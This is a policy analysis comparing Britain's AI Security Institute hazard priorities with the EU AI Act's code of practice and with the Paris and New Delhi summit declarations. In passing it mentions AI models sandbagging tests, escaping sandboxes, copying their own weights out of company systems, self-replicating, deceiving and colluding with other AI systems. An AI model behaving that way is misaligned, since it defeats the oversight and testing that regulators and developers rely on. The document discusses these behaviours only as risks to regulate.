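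AISI's leadership changed a good deal in 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September to become vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist, had moved to an organisation called Resolution by October, when he gave evidence to MPs (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Such departures matter more to AISI than they would to a regulator with legal powers, because AISI has only its expertise and companies' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the same committee asked the government to protect both.

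Developers' goodwill had already proved an unreliable basis for access to models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 12 October the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that access had taken some negotiation and that the US government was involved.

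Burnham's reorganisation put AISI at the centre of government, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also contains 10 Downing Street, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The former science minister Lord Vallance chairs Burnham's AI Taskforce, which is in the same office under the senior minister Louise Haigh. The taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and leads on AI adoption in the public sector. Working alongside it could give AISI a chance to object early to a risky plan, or put AISI under pressure not to object.

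### AISI's priority hazards in late 2026

The six areas in the May 2025 agenda remain AISI's fullest public list of hazards. AISI chose them because they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and did not rank them. Its work in 2026 covered all six.

| Hazard | What AISI fears | Examples of work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Attacks on critical infrastructure and more profitable cybercrime | Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 |
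| Dual-use science | Scientific abilities that also help people do harm | Safeguards for open biological models |
| Criminal misuse | Technical help with fraud and other crimes | Tests based on three fraud and cybercrime scenarios |
| Autonomous systems | Harmful action without meaningful human oversight | Tests of sabotage, sandbox escape and monitoring |
| Societal resilience | Overreliance, economic disruption and failures in essential systems | A pilot study of productivity at work |
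| Human influence | Manipulation, deception and emotional dependence | Tests of whether chatbots admit to being AI |

This list is longer than the 2023 list and keeps its concerns, except for bias and privacy. If Britain were moving towards a narrow security agenda, the list should have shrunk towards cyberattacks and weapons. Ministers have also begun to follow AISI on loss of control. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office named loss of control as a risk to hospitals and utilities that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might address.

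On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, in a session that Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability "to oversee and control them". This most recent addition, AI that builds AI, was not one of the six areas in 2025, but AISI's interest in it predates the renaming. In 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it paid the research group Epoch AI to ask AI researchers how soon their own work might be automated.

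## Why Britain did not sign the Paris declaration

On 11 February 2025, three days before Peter Kyle renamed AISI, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which the EU signed. The summit was the third in the series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park, so British critics saw the refusal as a retreat. But the government said it refused because the statement did too little about security. If that was the reason, the episode is good evidence that British and EU framing still differed, but the record fits other explanations at least as well.

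### What the signatories agreed

The full title is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the final text, which lists six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
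- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs and growth
- sustainability for people and the planet
- international cooperation on governance

The declaration committed its signatories to very little. Nine countries had founded a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and saw a need for other observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed UN plans for a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, and called for a "global reflection" on subjects ranging from humanitarian law to gender equality and linguistic diversity.

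The Paris declaration covers safety in one short paragraph near the end. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the declaration, and the noun "security" does not appear at all. The signatories left out catastrophic harm, loss of control, biological dangers and the testing of models, all of which governments had discussed at Bletchley.

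They also did not address a task left unfinished since May 2024, when governments in Seoul agreed to work out when the risk from a frontier model becomes severe and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the statement the week before the summit, pointed out that the draft contained neither thresholds nor a plan for setting them. The final statement also lacks both.

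News reports put the number of signatories at between 57 and 61, partly because some counted organisations as well as countries. The signatories included China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada. By 6 February, the EU's member states had voted unanimously for the Commission to endorse the text on the EU's behalf, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

Britain did support two other initiatives in Paris. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Britain among ten governments backing a coalition on AI's environmental effects. Keir Starmer's spokesperson said Britain had also backed a statement on cybersecurity, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

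### The British and American reasons

The British government said it "agreed with much" of the declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, it complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security".

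These reasons concern what was missing from the declaration. But the minister responsible for AI said "there were areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*), which sounds more like an objection to something it included.

Downing Street denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US", a spokesperson said. According to the Irish Examiner, Starmer's spokesperson also said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". That claim is hard to believe, because Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) had reported the day before that the US was unlikely to sign the current draft, and JD Vance had just criticised European regulation in front of the other delegations.

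The American government gave no official reasons for not signing, so Vance's speech is the best guide to them. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and thought excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also wanted AI to stay free of "ideological bias", and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. News reports said the US government also disliked the statement's references to inclusion and sustainability. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the defence think tank, cites a Times report that the US had wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations.

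Vance did talk about security, but mostly in relation to China. He warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence, and that countries buying technology from those governments were giving them access to their own information infrastructure. Hallam (2025) suggested in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Britain's reference to national security might also have been a veiled warning about China. If so, the two governments' reasons were more similar than they appeared, though no British minister said so.

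### A real difference over security

The declaration's text gives the British explanation some support, because it contains almost nothing on AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. Kyle, who represented Britain in Paris, spoke about both in Munich three days later. If the Times was right, the United States wanted the statement to include less about extreme risks, while Britain was asking for more about national security.

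However, ministers never explained what they would have added. Lord Vallance, the science minister, was asked in writing whether Britain would suggest amendments. His answer of 26 February, published in Hansard, named none and repeated the spokesperson's reasons almost word for word. On 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted to remove, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). He offered to write to her with "the precise details", but no such letter seems to be public.

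Another peer, the Earl of Effingham, asked the same thing in July and did get a letter. In it, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated the government's two reasons in its usual words. She added that the government still intended to bring forward AI legislation, which would have to fit "within a broader global approach to AI security". The letter shows that ministers kept to the same explanation for five months, but it isn't independent evidence that the explanation was true. If the government had a definite proposal on national security, it could probably have named it easily.

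When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain was "going backwards" after Bletchley and Seoul, Vallance pointed to AISI's work on models and its links with similar bodies abroad, according to Parallel Parliament. That is a fair defence of Britain's concern about frontier risk, but it doesn't explain the refusal to sign, because Britain could have signed and kept AISI. Ministers weren't much clearer about global governance themselves. In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, said much the same as the Paris signatories when she told the Lords that Britain was promoting "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" through the summits, the G7, the UN and other countries' AI security institutes, according to Hansard.

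### Deference to Washington

The timing is consistent with Britain deferring to the United States. Reports of American objections appeared on 10 February. By the next morning, *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, mentioned reports that neither country would sign. The order of events would be the same if Britain had reached its own decision and waited to announce it.

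Britain had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Donald Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal to sign partly because it preserved "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, said it was unclear whether the government objected to anything in the statement or was just trying to please Trump and American investors.

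The best evidence that Britain was not simply obeying Washington is that it backed the coalition on sustainable AI at the same summit. The US was not on the list of supporting governments, and AI's environmental effects were reportedly among the subjects it wanted left out of the declaration. But the coalition attracted much less attention than the declaration, so joining it was less likely to cause offence.

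A milder version of this explanation is that Britain followed the US without being told to. Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, told Transformer before the summit that if the Americans did not sign, Britain should "strongly consider also declining". An AI agreement is worth less to everyone else if it leaves out the country with most of the leading developers, and British officials could have reached that view without pressure from Washington.

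### A text too weak to sign

Many people who worry about advanced AI disliked the statement. Bradley said the leaked draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Carroll (2025) reported in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called its account of how to achieve safety "completely meaningless". Zvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thought the statement was worse than nothing. But Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from Bletchley's talk of existential threats.

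The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised both the statement and the government. Its director, Gaia Marcus, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and offered no tools to hold companies accountable. Her colleague Michael Birtwistle told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with in it.

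Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more hostile to the refusal. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. His main concern was misinformation, the one risk that the signatories promised to keep addressing, so the statement had more substance for Full Fact than for someone worried about biological weapons.

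The complaint about governance has a little support in the drafts. In the version of the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) circulated on 7 February, the participants said they had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance. In the final version they only took note of discussions elsewhere. But governments often sign vague communiqués. Signing this one would have done Britain little harm, while refusing risked offending France, so the weakness of the text is unlikely to explain the refusal on its own. Vallance also said that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team, so it should have had a chance to ask for something stronger.

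### What the EU's signature shows

When the EU signed the declaration, which safety researchers thought nearly worthless, its own AI Act already covered weapons and loss of control among the systemic risks. The EU's signature and Britain's refusal therefore don't show that Britain cared more about those dangers than the EU did.

EU governments asked for changes before the vote, and the drafters revised the text in response, according to the Council of the European Union. Only Italy attached a statement to the result, saying it wanted to know more about the public-interest platform before joining. Perhaps the other governments were indifferent to the risks the declaration left out, or thought the AI Act was the right place to deal with them. They would also have found it awkward to reject the declaration of a summit that a fellow member state was hosting.

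The statement's terms "human rights based" and "human-centric" suited the EU because they were close to what legislators had written into the AI Act. However, British ministers never publicly objected to those terms, so Britain's refusal to sign is poor evidence of a disagreement about rights.

### New Delhi, a year later

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, and this time Britain, the US, China and the EU all endorsed its declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports endorsements from 88 countries and organisations, and a few more joined later.

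By the standard it set in Paris, Britain should have had trouble with the New Delhi declaration too. In the version published as the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the participants recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and favour "industry-led voluntary measures". They call understanding "the potential security aspects" important but do not specify those aspects. The text does not mention national security, loss of control or government testing, and it does not use the words "risk" or "safety". The new initiatives, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, are all voluntary. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated on 10 February, has the same security paragraph, so nobody strengthened it in the last days before the declaration came out.

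| | Bletchley 2023 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm and loss of control | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Security | Particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Only the adjective "secure" | A general paragraph |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain | Signed | Refused | Endorsed |
| US | Signed | Refused | Endorsed |
| EU | Signed | Signed | Endorsed |

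The New Delhi declaration's paragraph on security was slightly better than the Paris one, but hardly enough to satisfy a government that had wanted answers to "harder questions". The larger change was that the US was now willing to sign. The text also left out human rights, gender equality, the word "inclusive" and the United Nations, which brought it closer to what the US had reportedly wanted a year earlier. Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi therefore suggests that security alone did not explain its refusal in Paris, and that the American position mattered. Most likely, Britain did think the Paris statement was poor, and the American refusal made it much easier to act on that opinion, whereas in New Delhi Britain would have had to refuse without the US.

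Another possibility is that "opportunity" mattered more in Paris than ministers admitted. The New Delhi declaration has a whole section on economic growth. The British delegation went to New Delhi to promote growth, jobs and better public services, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026). In the announcement, David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, mentioned "robust and fair safety standards", but nobody mentioned national security. Two summits are too few to distinguish this explanation from the American one.

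The EU endorsed a declaration that left out the human rights language it had accepted in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also launched a competition on the trip to develop "sovereign, large-scale European AI models", according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). The Indian hosts had built the summit around access and development, so the declaration is weak evidence of a change in either British or EU framing. But Lammy and Virkkunen both chose to promote investment and AI capacity at home alongside it.

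## Systemic risk in the EU code of practice, compared with the British list

Summit declarations commit governments to very little, so they are weak evidence of how either side understands AI risk. The EU's code of practice is better evidence, because companies can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is also the closest EU counterpart to AISI's research agenda, since both deal with the most advanced models and list hazards.

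The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed this meant 5 to 15 companies, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind.

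### What a provider has to do

A company that signs the chapter makes ten commitments. *AI Act Documents*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, reproduces them in full. The company first adopts a framework, a document that explains how it will manage systemic risk. The company must set out when it will run quick tests during development and which safeguards it would add at each level of danger, and estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it.

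Next, the company identifies the risks that its model poses and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. It then analyses each risk by testing the model, collecting outside evidence such as records of past incidents, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must draw out as much of the model's capability as a real attacker could, and guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. The drafters thought at least 20 business days would be enough for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must usually test the model as well, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

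The company must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has dealt with the problem, which could mean delaying the release, restricting access or recalling the model. The drafters set no common limit, so each company chooses its own tiers and justifies them to the AI Office.

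To reduce a risk, a company might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted users at first. It must also protect the model against theft. At a minimum, its defences should withstand a criminal operation comparable to ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. They should also withstand insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. A company can skip these protections if its model is less capable than one anybody can already download.

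By the time the model goes on sale, the company must give the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. In some cases it can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

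Someone inside the company must be responsible for all this. The drafters separated the roles of managing a risk, monitoring those who manage it, and checking that the whole arrangement works. One accepted solution is a chief risk officer who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on these rules as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification, so companies may have found them hard to apply. The paper includes a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

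Finally, the company must report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report runs from the moment it learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

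A company has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The procedure therefore covers rights, though the drafters treated attacks on infrastructure as much more urgent.

### The four mandatory risks and the search for others

Every provider covered by the chapter must assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** A model could make weapons easier to obtain or more destructive, or contribute to an accident.
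- **Loss of control.** People could become unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

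The company must then look for other risks, starting with the kinds of harm named in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The drafters supplied a long list of examples, including major accidents, privacy, discrimination, non-human welfare, economic security, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

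After compiling its own list of risks, the provider decides which ones are systemic. A systemic risk has to meet all the conditions in the Act's definition, including that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. So a provider must consider discrimination, but may conclude that it fails one of these conditions. The provider then needs no risk tiers or external tests for discrimination. It must still describe to the AI Office how it searched for risks, which gives officials a chance to disagree.

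The company also has to consider possible sources of risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that these include a model's ability to keep learning and its tendency to collude with other AI systems, both of which matter for agents. The list also includes discriminatory bias and disregard for fundamental rights. A company could therefore come across bias while studying another danger, even if it had ruled out discrimination as a systemic risk.

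In practice, people may come to treat the four mandatory risks as the only systemic risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public index that grades AI models on systemic risk using only these four categories. The categories are convenient for the researchers who built the index, who can sort existing tests under them, but the index gives no grade for discrimination or privacy.

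### How discrimination left the mandatory list

Large-scale discrimination was originally one of the code's six main risks. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the first draft listed it with cyber offences, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, automated AI research, and large-scale manipulation. Even then, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the drafters paid too much attention to "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" and too little to already documented harms to rights (CDT, 2024).

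The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists five mandatory systemic risks and merges automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". Discrimination is still on the list, but it now covers only illegal, large-scale discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies, not from deliberate misuse. Privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images are on a separate list of risks that companies must consider but do not have to treat as systemic.

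The drafters also said that they chose the mandatory risks using more than the conditions in the AI Act. They asked whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. These criteria favoured risks that AI companies and government institutes were already testing for. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters promised to take account of standards and metrics from AI safety institutes.

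The third draft of the code, from March 2025, moved discrimination to the optional list and kept the other four risks mandatory. Less than four weeks earlier, Peter Kyle had made a similar change in Britain by excluding bias from AISI's work. The two explanations were also alike. Kyle said his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, and CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' view that rights risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". There is no public evidence that either decision influenced the other.

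Critics objected quickly. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT told Euronews (2025) that the draft confirmed "what many of us had feared". In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations protested to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission about the downgrading of fundamental rights and protections for children. Tech Policy Press reported that the lead negotiators of the AI Act also wrote to her publicly, saying they had never meant assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary.

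The dispute depended on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to the most advanced models. The drafters seem to have reasoned that much weaker models can discriminate too, so discrimination is not a frontier risk. The negotiators replied that the drafters had confused two questions: high capability helps determine which models the law covers, but the provider of a covered model must then assess all the serious risks it poses. The AI Act gives each side some support, because its definition of systemic risk contains the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" but also names fundamental rights.

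CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against people who spoke it. This shows that at least one kind of bias can get worse as models improve, but not that the bias is specific to the frontier. However, a strict reading of "specific" would also call the mandatory risks into question, because weaker models can help people write malware or propaganda too. The drafters presumably kept those risks because a better model makes much larger attacks possible, and bias in a model that thousands of other products depend on could grow in much the same way.

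CDT was more persuasive about the other laws, which left a gap in the protection of rights that the drafters were not closing. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, such as a program for sorting job applications. If such a program is biased because of its underlying model, the company that built the program may be unable to remove the bias. A system can also include one of the most advanced models without falling into any of the Act's regulated categories. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to rights. Data protection law covers only some models, and regulators have to decide which ones case by case.

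Others disliked the mandatory list for the opposite reason. *EU AI Act*, a response from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, objected that loss of control was closer to science fiction and hard for open developers to assess. It argued that companies should concentrate on more immediate problems. The drafters still kept loss of control on the list.

In the final text, the drafters replaced the optional list with the compulsory search for other risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise and notes that the four specified risks contain almost no reference to fundamental rights except under manipulation. According to IAPP, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiators, thought the final version secured important provisions on rights. In their closing statement, the drafters mentioned "difficult trade-offs"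 and legal constraints but did not return to discrimination. They also urged the Commission to announce that the systemic-risk duties cover only risks specific to the frontier, so they had evidently not changed their minds.

### Legal force and signatories

The legal obligations come from the AI Act rather than the code, but a company can follow the code to show that it has met them. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. When a company signs, officials mainly check whether it keeps its commitments under the code. A company that refuses to sign must prove in some other way that it complies with the Act.

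*Regulating AI Agents* and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* both describe this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies if it follows the code. The Commission more cautiously calls it "a simple and transparent way to demonstrate compliance". The drafters went further in the third draft, noting that adherence was not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that followed every step but overlooked an obvious danger would probably be unwise to rely on its signature. Signatories may also face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

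The AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year after the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include all three models that the drafters gave as examples, which few people will still be using by then.

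Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed the code at the start. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI, the developer of Grok |
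| Refused | Meta |

Most of the smaller signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model advanced enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply. The developers of the Chinese models that AISI has tested have not signed the code. They have the same legal duties as other developers if they sell such models in the EU, but the AI Office can't hold them to the code's timetable or its rules on outside testing.

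Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Two weeks later, xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, which covers extreme risks (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The company said that it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). It must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. xAI, at least, found the chapter on extreme risks easier to accept than the rest of the code.

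According to Bertuzzi, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The largest of those companies have remained signatories. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, just before fines became possible, OpenAI published an account of how its practices matched the code. Signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to agree on how to apply the code consistently.

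### The two lists side by side

The table compares the final code with AISI's six research areas, including the exclusion that Kyle announced in February 2025.

| Hazard | EU code | AISI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Mandatory; large, sophisticated attacks | Priority; also covers more profitable everyday cybercrime | Shared |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory; also covers accidents | Part of its work on dual-use science | Shared |
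| Loss of control | Mandatory | Priority, under autonomous systems | Shared |
| Manipulation | Mandatory if aimed at large populations or important decision-makers | Priority; also covers emotional dependence on chatbots | Defined differently |
| Fraud | Not named | Priority, under criminal misuse | Mostly British |
| Child sexual abuse material | An example to consider, as illegal content | Priority, under criminal misuse | Defined differently |
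| Overreliance and economic disruption | Only through broad examples, such as economic security | Priority, under societal resilience | Defined differently |
| Discrimination | An example to consider | Excluded | EU only |
| Privacy | An example to consider | No longer a listed area | EU only |
| Environment and concentration of power | Examples to consider | Not listed | EU only |

All four of the EU's mandatory risks have a close British counterpart. The EU and British definitions of loss of control are almost interchangeable. The EU's drafters listed deception and self-replication among the possible causes of loss of control, and AISI was already looking for both in 2023. The drafters also included AI systems that create or improve other AI systems, which AISI's directors warned Andy Burnham about in November 2026.

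The two sides differ more on manipulation. The EU's drafters worried about influence over elections and important decisions, and mentioned democratic processes and exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity. AISI studies political persuasion too, but also what happens to lonely people who become attached to chatbots. A provider in the EU would have to deal with such attachment through the wider search, as a possible risk to public mental health.

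Crime is the clearest addition on the British list. A model that helps thousands of petty criminals defraud pensioners would be an obvious subject for AISI. In the EU, its provider could argue that such fraud was neither sophisticated enough to count as cyber offence nor specific to the most capable models. This is the opposite of what one would expect if British policy focused only on catastrophe and EU policy on harm to ordinary people.

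The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) provides a third list, which helps to show how unusual these choices are. It has sections on all four of the EU's mandatory risks, and also on criminal activity, the labour market and human autonomy, which are closer to AISI's agenda. It has no separate section on discrimination or privacy. In March 2025, CDT accused the EU's drafters of departing from an international consensus, citing the report's previous edition, which counted privacy and the environment as systemic risks. That argument is harder to make from the 2026 edition, although the report summarises science and can't settle what EU law requires.

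### One model under both systems

Suppose a company builds a model that can find unknown flaws in electricity grid software and write programs to exploit them. In the EU, the company must assess the risk of cyber offence whether or not it believes the danger is real. It might begin with a scenario in which criminals cut off power to a whole region. It would then test a version of the model with few or no safeguards, give it the tools such criminals would have, and normally bring in outside evaluators.

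The company also needs to define its tiers. It might set the lowest at finding known flaws, the next at breaking into a small simulated network, and the highest at attacking a well-defended grid operator without human help. If the model reached the middle tier, the company might release it to the public only with filters that block requests for attacks, and offer the full version only to vetted security firms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for rules of this kind, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the EU chapter.

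The company sends its report to the AI Office by the day of release. If criminals later use the model to do irreversible damage to a grid, the company has two days to report this after learning that its model was involved. Officials can demand more information, and the Commission can fine the company for breaking the AI Act. But until something goes wrong, officials depend heavily on what the company tells them. In November 2026 several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

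In Britain, AISI would ask to test the same model before its release. If the company agreed, AISI's own staff would see how far the model could get through a simulated attack. They would tell the company and the government what they found, and the National Cyber Security Centre could warn grid operators. The company might improve its safeguards, but it could release the model unchanged, because AISI's tests have no pass mark. If the company refused access, AISI would have to wait and test the public version.

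The amendment the British government tabled in October 2026 might not help much. On the critical reading described earlier, ministers could require a developer to test its model once an energy company relied on it, but in this example the attackers are the ones relying on the model.

The British government may learn about a danger sooner and first-hand, while EU officials have more power to act on it. Both would accept that the danger was real and describe it in much the same way.

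The EU and British approaches would diverge if a model ranked women's job applications below men's. In the EU, the model's provider would have to consider the risk of discrimination, but could then argue that older models did the same and assess it no further. The AI Office could challenge that decision. In Britain, AISI would not take up the issue, and a rejected applicant would have to rely on the Equality Act and existing regulators.

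### A British list in an EU law

There is a good case that the EU has adopted the frontier framing for these models. All four mandatory risks were prominent in British policy at least as early as in EU policy, and the drafters wanted to limit the duties to a handful of frontier companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects "frontier AI developers" to test and secure their models. METR's template combines the chapter with common elements of companies' own safety policies and with a Californian law on frontier AI, which would be harder to do if the EU had a fundamentally different idea of the problem.

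The alternative reading is that the EU has put a list of frontier risks inside a law that is still about products and rights. The drafters could not change the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and they told signatories to interpret the list in light of it. Companies have to report breaches of rights as serious incidents. The chapter covers only a few models, while most of the AI Act deals with everyday uses such as hiring and credit.

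The second reading describes the law better, but the first is probably a better guide to what companies will do, because they can satisfy much of the chapter by testing for the four specified risks and writing a few pages about the others. If the AI Office never questions those pages, the search for risks beyond the four will matter little.

It is also fairly clear that the EU moved towards Britain on rights. At the end of 2024, discrimination was still a mandatory risk in the draft code, but by July 2025 it was an example for companies to consider. The EU gave rights less prominence as well as adding new concerns, which brought its list closer to AISI's. Britain did not move towards the EU, since it had just excluded bias altogether.

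The EU's reason for moving is less clear. The drafters looked for risks that international bodies recognised and researchers could already test, which suggests that shared science shaped the list and supports convergence. But they finished while the Commission was under pressure to reduce the burden on AI companies, and a shorter mandatory list is easier to comply with.

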